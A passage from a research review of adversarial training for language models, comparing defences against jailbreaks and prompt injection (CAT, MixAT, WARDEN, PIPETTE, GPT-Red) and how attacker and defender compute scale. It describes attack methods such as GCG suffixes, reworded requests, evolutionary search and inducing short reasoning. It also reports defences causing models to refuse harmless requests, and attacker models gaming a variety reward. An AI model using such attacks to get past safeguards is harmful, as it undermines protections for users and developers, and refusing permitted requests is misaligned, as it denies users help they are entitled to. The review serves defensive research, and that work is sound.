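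The simplified model makes transfer easier than it is in practice, though. Moving a point by $\rho$ moves its embedding by at most $\rho$ times the largest singular value, so a large enough $\epsilon$ covers every change the second attacker can make, but a person rewriting a prompt has no such limit. The formula is also only an upper bound, and its singular values come from the trained matrix, so they may change with $\epsilon$.

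Fu and Wang used the bound to modify CAT. Very large singular values increase the bound's numerator and very small ones reduce its denominator, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on the spread of the singular values, $\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar{\sigma})^2$, where $\bar{\sigma}$ is their average and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. They tested the modified method, ER-CAT, on six models with six attacks.

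On a model called Vicuna, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 84.6% to 12.6%, and ER-CAT reduced it to 16.4%. ER-CAT preserved more of Vicuna's usefulness. A judge preferred the original Vicuna's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 77% of the time, compared with 37% after CAT and 65% after ER-CAT. On Llama 3.1, CAT preserved more usefulness than ER-CAT, as the judge's preference rate fell from 86% to 46% after CAT and to 30% after ER-CAT.

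These tests don't isolate the effect of the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the loss on harmful requests a weight of 0.5 in CAT but 0.1 in ER-CAT, and that difference alone could explain Vicuna's better answers. When they increased the weight of the penalty fivefold, neither robustness nor usefulness changed in a consistent direction.

Training on text attacks can also protect against attacks beyond those in the training set. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five models on GCG suffixes of various lengths. Their theory, for a similar simplified transformer, ties the error under attack to

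$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where the two $M$s are the suffix lengths in testing and training. If an attacker makes suffixes four times as long, the developer only has to double the length used in training. In the experiments, training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% on every model. This helps the developer because searching for long suffixes takes more memory and time, but the result covers only attacks that add a suffix.

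### Requests in other words

Dékány and colleagues retested the earlier methods with seven attacks: the plain request, GCG, AutoDAN, a collection of jailbreaks written by people, and three methods that use a language model to reword the request (PAIR, TAP and PAP). On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% and that of the human-written jailbreaks from 82.5% to 5%. It did not lower the success rates of two of the rewording methods. PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70%, and TAP's stayed at 47.5%.

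An attacker can try several methods on the same request, so Dékány and colleagues also count the requests on which at least one of the seven methods worked.

| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | – | – |
| LAT | 97.5% | 67.5% | 75% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Reworded requests only | 77.5% | 70% | 85% |
| MixAT | 15% | 25% | 15% |
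| MixAT with some GCG | 7.5% | 15% | 5% |

The LAT and CAT rows show results for models that Dékány and colleagues trained themselves with public code. LAT's developers released a Llama 3 model that does better, at 40%, but Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce it.

Tests with PAIR can rank CAT and R2D2 in opposite orders. On Zephyr, Xhonneux and colleagues measured success rates of 10% against CAT and 60% against R2D2. Dékány and colleagues tested the released versions of these models and measured 42.5% against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2. When they counted a success by any of their attacks, the rates were close, at 70% for CAT and 77.5% for R2D2. CAT cost about a tenth as much to train, so here too the cheaper attack gave developers similar robustness.

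### Adding text attacks to the training

MixAT, Dékány and colleagues' own method, combines text and embedding attacks. In half of the training batches, the embedding attack starts from a request that a language model has reworded using one of PAP's 40 persuasion strategies. The other batches start from the original request. MixAT cost $11 on Zephyr, including less than a dollar for the rewording, compared with $20 for CAT, because it needs fewer training steps.

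Combining the two kinds of attack protected better than using either alone or alternating between them. Alternating let 22.5% of requests through on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3. Generating new attacks during training also helped. When Dékány and colleagues instead prepared all the attacks beforehand on the original model, the share of requests that got through on Llama 3 rose from 25% to 52.5%. A developer who can't repeat the search during training therefore loses much of the benefit.

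Adding GCG, a text attack, to 10% of the training batches roughly halved Zephyr's remaining failures but raised the cost of training from about $11 to $80. Dékány and colleagues judged this too expensive to use by default, so a cheaper text attack would directly help a developer who trains this way.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested these defences with a different kind of attack. Its prompts come from a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, including the beginning. Given the opening of a harmful reply, the model writes prompts that could naturally have come before it. On 100 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the original Llama 3, 94% against the LAT version, 88% against the CAT version and 77% against the MixAT version with GCG.

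Hu and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training searches thoroughly around each training prompt, but the prompts cover too few of the ways to ask for something. They had the diffusion model write 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful requests, kept the 16 most successful for each, and ran CAT on those. The diffusion attack's success rate on Llama 3 fell to 32%. In a separate comparison, it fell from 54% to 22% as the number of different prompts per request rose from one to 16.

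The embedding attacks were still necessary. When a model was trained on the same prompts without them, the diffusion attack succeeded on only 23% of requests, but an attack that repeatedly alters the prompt at random succeeded on 88%. Adding the embedding attacks to training reduced the random attack's success rate to 0%. Part of the gain against the diffusion attack may come from Hu and colleagues using the same kind of generator in training and testing, though on different requests.

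Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept the attacks as they were and changed how much each one counts. Ordinary training averages the losses $L_i$ over the $n$ attacked examples in a batch. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average with

$$\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)$$

A small $\tau$ concentrates training on the most damaging attacks, and a large one weights all attacks almost equally, as in an ordinary average. With $\tau=1$ and two attacks whose losses are 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight. The version of WARDEN that worked best on Mistral recalculates $\tau$ at every step. On that model, it reduced CAPO's average attack success rate from 44% to 21%, and CAT's from 10% to 6%.

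Zhang and colleagues tested only plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They left out the rewording attacks, against which CAT is weakest. They acknowledge that giving more weight to the hardest known attacks doesn't guarantee protection against very different ones.

### Harmless requests

These methods can make a model refuse many harmless requests. Dékány and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of 250 such requests. Llama 3 answered 98% of them before training, 48% after CAT and 40% after MixAT. Zephyr answered 99% before training, 34% after R2D2, 51% after CAT and 74% after MixAT. After LAT, Zephyr still answered 93%, but nearly every harmful request succeeded under at least one attack.

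Focusing training on the hardest attacks can make a model refuse more harmless requests. On Zephyr, WARDEN nearly halved the attack success rate compared with CAPO, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama 3, one version of WARDEN with CAT stopped every attack tested but lowered that share from 100% to 65%.

The usual benchmarks can miss the damage because evaluators often run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message in a deployed product. The Zephyr model trained with R2D2 scored slightly higher on MMLU than the original model, yet answered only 42.5% of a set of harmless requests such as "Tell me a story". When Xhonneux and colleagues asked it 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, it refused 308, and the CAT version refused 217.

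Refusing more requests of every kind also makes a model look more robust, so it is fairer to compare models that are equally willing to help. Hu and colleagues varied the training settings to compare models this way, and their method resisted the diffusion attack better than CAT or MixAT at every level of willingness. Developers can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. Dékány and colleagues found that scaling MixAT's weight changes to between half and full strength kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

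### Prompt injection

Training on embedding attacks has worked less well against prompt injection. Chen and colleagues added ten adjustable vectors to each injected text and optimised them for five or ten steps. They trained six versions of Llama 3.1 this way, with the vectors scattered through the injection, placed between sentences or put at the end. These models followed between 2.2% and 7.0% of a standard set of fixed injections, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on fixed text injections alone. Ten steps protected better than five but did more damage to general performance. In the worst case, the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 46.5% before training to 25.9% afterwards.

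Fixed injections are an easy test, though. The model that followed only 1.8% of them failed in 89.1% of cases against an evolutionary search with up to 800 attempts. Chen and colleagues report no such search against the models trained on embedding attacks, so we don't know how well those models would resist one.

Training on text attacks found by a search did help. It reduced the evolutionary search's success rate from 89.1% to 29.2% with the same loss function, and to 12.3% with a new one that Chen and colleagues designed. The training attacks came from PAIR, so the protection carried over from one kind of text search to another.

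At the rate of about $5 an hour that Dékány and colleagues use in their estimates, the 288 processor-hours of that training would cost around $1,440, plus fees for the attacker and judge models. That is at least 45 times the $32 that CAT cost on a model of the same size, but a company that sells access to its model could easily pay it. If the cost grows in proportion to model size, the same training would take about $144,000 of processor time for a model a hundred times larger.

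## Who gains more from the same extra compute?

Howe and colleagues found that doubling both attackers' and defenders' compute raised the attack success rate at every model size they compared. However, larger models gained more from adversarial training, and if that trend continues, defenders could eventually have the advantage.

### The models and the attacks

The experiment needed models that differed in little besides size, so the team, which included Gleave, used Pythia, a family of ten open models trained on the same text (about 300 billion tokens). They turned the models into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 20,000 examples per task. They also tested Qwen2.5, a more capable family, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

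Six of the seven tasks were classification tasks. The models had to decide whether an email was spam (Spam), whether a film review was positive (IMDB), which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful (Helpful) or more harmless (Harmless), whether two strings were the same (PasswordMatch), and which of two words was longer (WordLength). In the seventh task, StrongREJECT, Qwen2.5 chat models received harmful questions and GPT-4o judged whether they had answered. Most of the work used classifiers because an attack on a classifier either flips the label or doesn't, and because even tiny models can do most of the classification tasks.

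All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the prompt. RandomToken tries random ten-token strings until one works. GCG uses the gradient to improve a separate ten-token string for each example. BEAST builds a 25-token string one token at a time without using the gradient, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step.

Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes harder to attack. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on WordLength.

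The effect of extra attack compute was much more regular. Howe and colleagues describe it with a power law for the odds of success:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=c\,C^{a}$$

Here $p$ is the attack success rate, $C$ is the compute spent on the attack, and $c$ and $a$ are constants that depend on the model, task and attack. If $a=1$, ten times the compute gives ten times the odds of success.

### Training against GCG

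In each round of adversarial training, the program attacked 200 training examples with GCG and added the results to a pool. It then trained the model on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool, favouring recent attacks and those that raised the loss most. The number of attack iterations per example rose from 8 to 64 during the run, because a partly trained model resists a weak attack almost completely. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, which kept total compute roughly similar.

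On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training reduced GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more compute overall because each round required more.

The protection carried over to some other attacks. Models of every size trained on GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. When GCG placed its string 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string went at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. That attack takes more compute because a change at the start of a prompt prevents the program from reusing earlier calculations. The team ran this test only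 once per model.

Training on RandomToken, a weak attack, gave models little protection against GCG, a strong one. It lowered GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and large models benefited less.

### A slope below one

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute GCG needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted the results on logarithmic scales, where a straight line represents a power law:

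$$A=k\,D^{b}$$

$D$ is the compute spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacks. $A$ is the compute an attacker needs per example to reach a 2% success rate. The constant $k$ sets the height of the line, and $b$ is its slope. With $b=1$, doubling $D$ would double $A$, so the success rate would stay at 2% if both sides doubled their compute.

In the main graph, which covers nine Pythia models on Spam, every slope is below 1. The paper gives no fitted values, so any specific number for $b$ is an assumption. If $b$ were 0.5, doubling the defender's compute would mean the attacker needed 41% more, and an attacker whose compute had also doubled would have more than enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio is then $R=D/A=D^{1-b}/k$, which rises with $D$ whenever $b$ is below 1. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attacker used a different attack or moved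 the string.

The graph compares the compute used for a whole defence with the compute used to attack one example. For the largest model, the defence used five rounds of 200 attacks, averaging about 36 iterations each, or about 36,000 GCG iterations in total. A full-strength attack in the tests took 128 iterations, so the search behind the entire defence was equivalent to about 280 such attacks, and the developer runs it only once. Someone who wants to get thousands of spam emails past the filter could easily use more compute than the developer did. But the number of attacks multiplies the attacker's total by the same factor before and after both sides double their compute, so it changes $k$ but not $b$.

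The paper also corrects an error in its operation counts. Its code sometimes undercounted operations when an evaluation ran on several processors, which affected only the 11.6-billion-parameter model. The team scaled that model's figures to match the others. The slope graph stops at 6.7 billion parameters, so the correction doesn't affect $b$.

### What a price cut does to the attacker's bill

Suppose search becomes $r$ times cheaper and the developer's budget stays the same. The developer can then afford $r$ times as much adversarial training, so the attacker needs $r^b$ times as much compute. The attacker also pays only $1/r$ as much for each unit of it. The cost of a successful attack therefore changes by a factor of

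$$\frac{r^{b}}{r}=r^{\,b-1}$$

With $r=10$ and $b=0.5$, the attacker's cost falls to 32% of what it was if both sides can use the cheaper search. If only the developer can use it, the attacker still needs $r^b$ times as much compute but pays the old price, so the attacker's cost rises to 3.2 times what it was.

| Assumed slope $b$ | Attack cost if both sides get a tenfold price cut | Attack cost if only the developer gets it |
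|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% of the old cost | 2.0 times the old cost |
| 0.5 | 32% | 3.2 times |
| 0.7 | 50% | 5.0 times |
| 0.9 | 79% | 7.9 times |

If the developer keeps a tenfold compute saving private, an attack takes ten times as much compute as it would if attackers had the saving too, whatever the slope $b$. So for most plausible values of $b$, whether attackers have access to the more efficient search matters more than the slope.

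The power law for the odds turns this into a success rate for an attacker with a fixed budget. Suppose the attacker could only just afford a 2% success rate before the price cut. With $b=0.5$, they can now afford 3.2 times the compute that a 2% success rate requires. Their success rate rises to about 6% if $a=1$, or 3.5% if $a=0.5$.

This calculation assumes that the power law holds beyond the amounts of training the team measured. It also assumes that cheaper search works like extra compute, finding the same attacks for less money, and that the developer spends the saving on more of the same training. A developer who spent the saving on making each training attack stronger, or on covering more kinds of request, might get a different slope.

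The formula also counts all of the developer's compute as search. This is nearly true of Howe and colleagues' training loop, where the program scores 128 candidate strings in every GCG iteration but makes only one training pass over 1,000 examples per round. It is less accurate for the latent attacks that He and colleagues studied, where search took about two-thirds of the compute. If search for those attacks needed a tenth of the compute, the developer could do 2.5 times as much training with the same total, and the attacker would need 16% as much compute as before, with the same assumed slope.

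$A$ includes only what the attacker spends on search. If search is 20% of the attacker's total spending, a fall in $A$ to 32% of its earlier value reduces the total by only about 14%.

### How much larger models help

Howe and colleagues plot the compute needed to attack a model against the compute used for its adversarial training, both as shares of its pretraining compute. The lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, which means a larger model needs relatively less adversarial training and takes relatively more compute to attack. The team argues that this shift matters more in the long run than the slope of any one model's line.

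In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) quantified part of the shift by reanalysing the team's public data, using analysis rules registered before examining any outcome. Canale estimated how much adversarial training it takes to hold a 128-iteration GCG attack to a 10% success rate. Across eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute required on Spam grew as $N^{0.60}$ (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78), where $N$ is the number of parameters. As a share of pretraining compute, the requirement fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponents for IMDB and PasswordMatch were lower, at 0.35 and 0.40.

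This exponent describes model size, so it isn't an estimate of $b$, but the two can be combined. Every GCG iteration runs the whole model, so 128 iterations cost the attacker ten times as much on a model ten times larger. According to Canale's estimate, the developer has to spend only about four times as much to keep the success rate at 10%. Both facts hold if

$$A\propto N^{\,1-0.6b}\,D^{b}$$

With $b=0.5$, a model ten times larger would cost about five times as much to attack after the same amount of adversarial training. A model about five times larger would cancel the attacker's gain from a tenfold price cut. These estimates are rough because $b$ is assumed and the two analyses use different target success rates.

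Developers don't usually build a model five times larger just to make it harder to attack, but they keep building larger models for other reasons. Howe and colleagues point out that a more capable model is also a more attractive target.

The estimate may be biased in favor of large models. Small models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably made them appear to need more compute to defend. The four smallest models all trained for the same number of rounds, and among them the exponent was 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether the estimate is biased. Weak evidence also suggested that the exponent rises with model size (p = 0.06). If it does, the developer's advantage from building larger models will shrink as models grow.

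Size doesn't help equally against every attack, either. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger ones were much harder to break with GCG but hardly any harder with old jailbreak templates, which take far less compute. A many-shot jailbreak fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, and Canale notes that it needs fewer examples to work on larger models. A trend measured with GCG may therefore overstate how much protection scale gives against attackers who can choose their method.

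### Could embedding attacks change the slope?

GCG uses a lot of compute to find attacks to train on. Howe and colleagues suggest that searching in a model's embeddings or hidden layers instead "could change offense-defense slopes to favor the defender". This matters because customers of a closed model can't use those attacks themselves.

Reducing the compute needed for training would not by itself change the slope, though. If every unit of training took $r$ times less compute and taught the model just as much, the attacker would need $k(rD)^b$ compute. That is $r^b$ times as much at every $D$, so the whole line would move up. An embedding step takes about a forty-fourth of the compute of a GCG step. If the two steps were equally useful for training, and search accounted for all of the training compute, the attacker would need 6.6 times as much compute with $b=0.5$. That would be a large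 one-off gain for the developer, but attackers would still gain from later increases in compute that both sides shared.

For the slope to rise, each further doubling of embedding training would have to add more protection than a doubling of GCG training does, and it could add less. Training on a weak attack can leave a model poorly protected. In Canale's reanalysis, no amount of training on RandomToken, which uses random strings, brought GCG's success rate down to 10% at any model size in the data, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Training on embedding attacks works much better than training on random strings, but it also protects poorly against some text attacks, particularly reworded requests.

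No one appears to have measured $b$ for this kind of training. The closest work is by He and colleagues, who made latent adversarial training more efficient for the same sort of classifier. They searched for each attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from some layers, then applied the attack to the full model. They also trained only an add-on with 0.0118% as many parameters as the model. Together, the two changes reduced the compute per training step by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. Without that loss, the same compute would allow 1.4 times as much training, which would raise the compute an attacker needs by 19% if $b$ were 0.5.

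A team could measure the slope fairly easily by training the Pythia classifiers on embedding attacks with several budgets, then recording how much compute GCG needs to reach 2% against each one.

### Spending compute on longer reasoning

A developer can also use compute when the model answers, by letting a reasoning model write out intermediate steps for longer before it replies. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and changed only the amount of reasoning.

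In one group of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Some attacks filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, and others used an attacker model that could revise its text up to 25 times. More attacker effort raised the success rate, but for a given amount of effort, longer reasoning by the target model usually pushed that rate towards zero. The same happened in most settings when the team hid instructions in a web page the model was reading.

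Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The team then tried the successful prompts from each level on the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

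When the defender used the most reasoning, a human attacker needed roughly twice as many attempts. An attacker whose attempts became ten times cheaper would more than make up for this modest gain.

Several attacks still worked. When an attacker model could reword harmful requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. If the new wording shows no harmful intent, OpenAI's policy may allow an answer that the automatic judge still counts as a successful attack. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but doesn't remove loopholes in the rule.

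Embedding attacks with no limit on the size of the vectors also succeeded nearly 100% of the time. A more practical attack got the model to reason less. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview, and a developer could watch for unusually short reasoning. Attacks also succeeded more often than in typical cases in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest for its setting, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops. The team calls this "nerd sniping" and warns that attackers could cause it deliberately.

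The defence also depends on keeping the reasoning private. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also resist attacks better when they reason for longer. But when attackers can see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently makes the models less robust. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, so the defence suits closed models best, though attackers may still find ways to extract their hidden steps.

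The developer pays for adversarial training once, but pays for longer reasoning with every answer, including the harmless ones. A more efficient attack algorithm helps the attacker without making longer reasoning any cheaper. A fall in the price of computing helps both sides, but it isn't clear who would gain more, because Zaremba and colleagues report no exponent comparable to $b$.

Adversarial training and extra reasoning may work best together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. Adversarial training brings attacked inputs closer to that data, and in the study's experiments, already robust models gained more from extra compute at answer time. Less robust models also began to benefit when the attack was weaker. If attacks take less compute to find, a developer who uses the savings to do more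 adversarial training might also get more protection from each extra step of reasoning.

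## Does finding more attacks make a model safer?

Cheaper search gives developers more attacks to train on. How much safer this makes their models depends on how varied the attacks are and whether developers can fix the weaknesses they find without making the models less useful. OpenAI's GPT-Red shows that a very large search can protect a deployed model against the attacks it finds. In another experiment, though, training on the larger of two collections of attacks gave the weaker defence.

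### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks on defender models that were learning to resist it at the same time. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards, so GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied ones.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on new scenarios in a copy of an earlier prompt-injection contest. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human red teamers found one in 13%. But in Nasr and colleagues' competition, people had done better than the automated search. GPT-Red's special training also helped. In ten new scenarios targeting a coding agent with access to sensitive data, GPT-Red got the agent to leak the data more often than GPT-5.5 did when simply told to attack, and it used fewer tokens.

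OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on injections written by GPT-Red, as it had trained each production model since GPT-5.3 on injections from weaker versions. In OpenAI's tests, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, the model fails a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. The fake-reasoning attacks that an early GPT-Red used against GPT-5.1 now work less than 10% of the time. OpenAI also tested whether the new model refuses more legitimate requests, and reports no loss of normal capabilities.

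The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the attacker the model trained against. OpenAI tested the model in environments it had kept out of training, so the model hadn't just memorised the scenarios. But another attacker might use methods that GPT-Red never found. Image classifiers with catastrophic overfitting did very well against their training attack and had no resistance to a stronger one. The figure is also an average over attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of working, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

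Training against prompt injections may also do little against jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### 7,132 attacks against 4,282

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool that finds more attacks also gives the developer a better defence. It compared two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. Each tool attacked an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the agent at least once in 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer hijacked it at least once in 33% and collected 4,282.

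The team trained one copy of the agent on each collection. They then attacked both copies in 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three methods that neither copy had seen. One was a fixed attack, and the other two were searches with about 250 attempts per task. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed 47.5% of the time against the most successful method, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection failed 27.5% of the time.

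The table gives this worst-case rate for two models and two ways of training. With reinforcement learning, the agent earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. With imitation, it learns to copy what the original model did when there was no injection. The last column is for PIPETTE, the team's own tool.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
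|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25% | 27.5% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15% | 20% | 5% |

PISmith's attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but most of the gaps are tiny. In the first row, 19 tasks were hijacked against 11. The other three rows differ by one or two tasks, and PISmith's attacks gave the stronger defence in one of them. On Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671), so only the Qwen rows compare a large collection with a much smaller one, and those two rows have opposite results. The 40 tasks were also a hard test. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team chose tasks in which simple attacks had already hijacked the unprotected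 Qwen model.

The results are therefore better evidence that thousands of extra attacks can fail to help than that they do harm. PIPETTE collected more attacks than either tool (8,299 on Qwen) and gave the strongest defence in every row.

### How an attacker gets stuck on one trick

He, Wang and colleagues think that PISmith's extra successes came largely from using the same few tricks on more tasks. Both tools learn through a method called GRPO, which makes this likely. For each task, the attacker model writes a group of injections. Each one gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and the program compares it with the rest of the group:

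$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes injections with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If one injection in a group of eight works, its $A_i$ is 2.65 and each failure's is −0.38, so training shifts the attacker model strongly towards whatever the successful injection did. If all eight fail, which happens often against a good defence, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

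The attacking model therefore learns mostly from the first trick that works. It repeats that trick, so its injections become more alike and it becomes less likely to find a second trick. Researchers call this mode collapse. It needn't be a problem for someone who only wants to break the target model, because one trick that works on many tasks is enough. But a developer who trains the target model on the results may fix one vulnerability and leave the others.

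Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) report in *PISmith* that when they used plain GRPO against MetaSecAlign, the variety of the injections collapsed and the average reward stayed near zero. They added a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker model's choice of each word is. The bonus applies when entropy falls below a threshold. It is large while few attacks work and shrinks to a small base value as more succeed. *PISmith* also gives extra weight to rare successes. These changes get the attacker past the stage where nearly everything fails, but it has less incentive to explore once it has found something that works.

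Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tried to reward variety directly in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, the paper that introduced RL-Hammer. They measured variety by how many words two injections shared or how far apart their embeddings were. The attacker model learned to earn this reward by changing capitalization, rewording sentences or putting irrelevant text in front, while still using the same trick.

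Older tools had the same problem. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes earlier automated red teamers that often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. In the research it announced, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a language model first brainstormed many different goals for the attacker. Each goal had its own way of judging success, because no single grader could cover them all. The attacker also earned a reward for varying its style.

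### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE rewards variety in how injections work, not in how they are worded. A language model reads each successful injection and writes a short explanation of how it draws the agent away from the user's task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. One common strategy is to pretend that the user's task is already finished. The program turns these explanations into vectors and looks for a small set of building blocks, called a dictionary, that can be combined to approximate all of them.

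When a new injection works, another language model grades how fully the dictionary explains it, on a scale that the program converts to a number $E$ between 0 and 1. The extra reward is

$$r_{\text{new}}=s\,(1-E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. A reworded version of a known trick might have $E=0.9$ and earn 0.1, while a new trick with $E=0.2$ would earn 0.8. Gibberish earns nothing, however original it is. The program rebuilds the dictionary at intervals so that the attacker can't keep collecting the reward for one new trick. It also keeps the old strategies in the dictionary, because otherwise the attacker could go back to a trick that the program had forgotten.

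The team used the same measure to check for mode collapse in the other two tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They built a dictionary from the attacks each tool had found up to a given point in its run, then graded how well the dictionary explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine intervals. PIPETTE reached about 0.60. This comparison favours PIPETTE because it trained on the same kind of score, and the team hasn't checked the grader against human judgement. The hijacking rates are better evidence, although the tools also differed in how many attacks they collected and how they sampled them.

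The full PIPETTE system, which also includes its own method of training the agent, did well against searches that revise the attack after each attempt. The next table gives the share of the 40 tasks in which each search hijacked the agent. TAP rewrites injections in a branching tree. SecOPD is another defence that trains the model.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
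| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None added | 50% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

A stronger attacker would probably succeed more often. A model with only 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks here, with up to 250 attempts per task. Nasr and colleagues ran the same kind of evolutionary search with Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 queries, and it beat a larger version of MetaSecAlign 96% of the time. The attacks in the table beat MetaSecAlign only 12.5% of the time.

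PIPETTE also attacks only the original agent and trains it on those attacks once, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only after retraining. The team suspects a second round would be hard to start, since a new attacker might succeed too rarely to learn anything.

### Agents that stop working

Training on attacks can make an agent less useful even when no one is attacking it. On 97 AgentDojo tasks without injections, the original Llama model completed 40%, but only 15% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks. Qwen fell from 62% to 49% after the same training. Reinforcement learning usually did less damage, but it still reduced Llama to between 26% and 30%. An agent that gives up easily also carries out fewer of an attacker's instructions, so the low hijacking rates after imitation training may partly reflect agents doing less overall.

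A refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, but an agent that reads a planted instruction in an email has to ignore the instruction and still use the rest of the email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scores zero for the whole run whether it obeys the attacker or ignores the attacker but stops before finishing the user's task. The score doesn't show which mistake the agent made, or where.

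PIPETTE therefore gives feedback on every token. During training, the developer knows exactly where the injection is. The program computes how likely the agent would be to write each token $y_j$ if someone had told it to ignore the injection, and how likely if someone had told it to obey:

$$\log\frac{P(y_j\mid\text{ignore the injection})}{P(y_j\mid\text{obey the injection})}$$

A positive value means the token fits an agent that is ignoring the attacker, and training makes such tokens more likely. The agent also learns to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. With these changes, Qwen completed 65% of the clean tasks, three percentage points more than the original model. But under the evolutionary search, the larger Qwen3.6-27B completed 90% of users' tasks, down from 97.5% before training.

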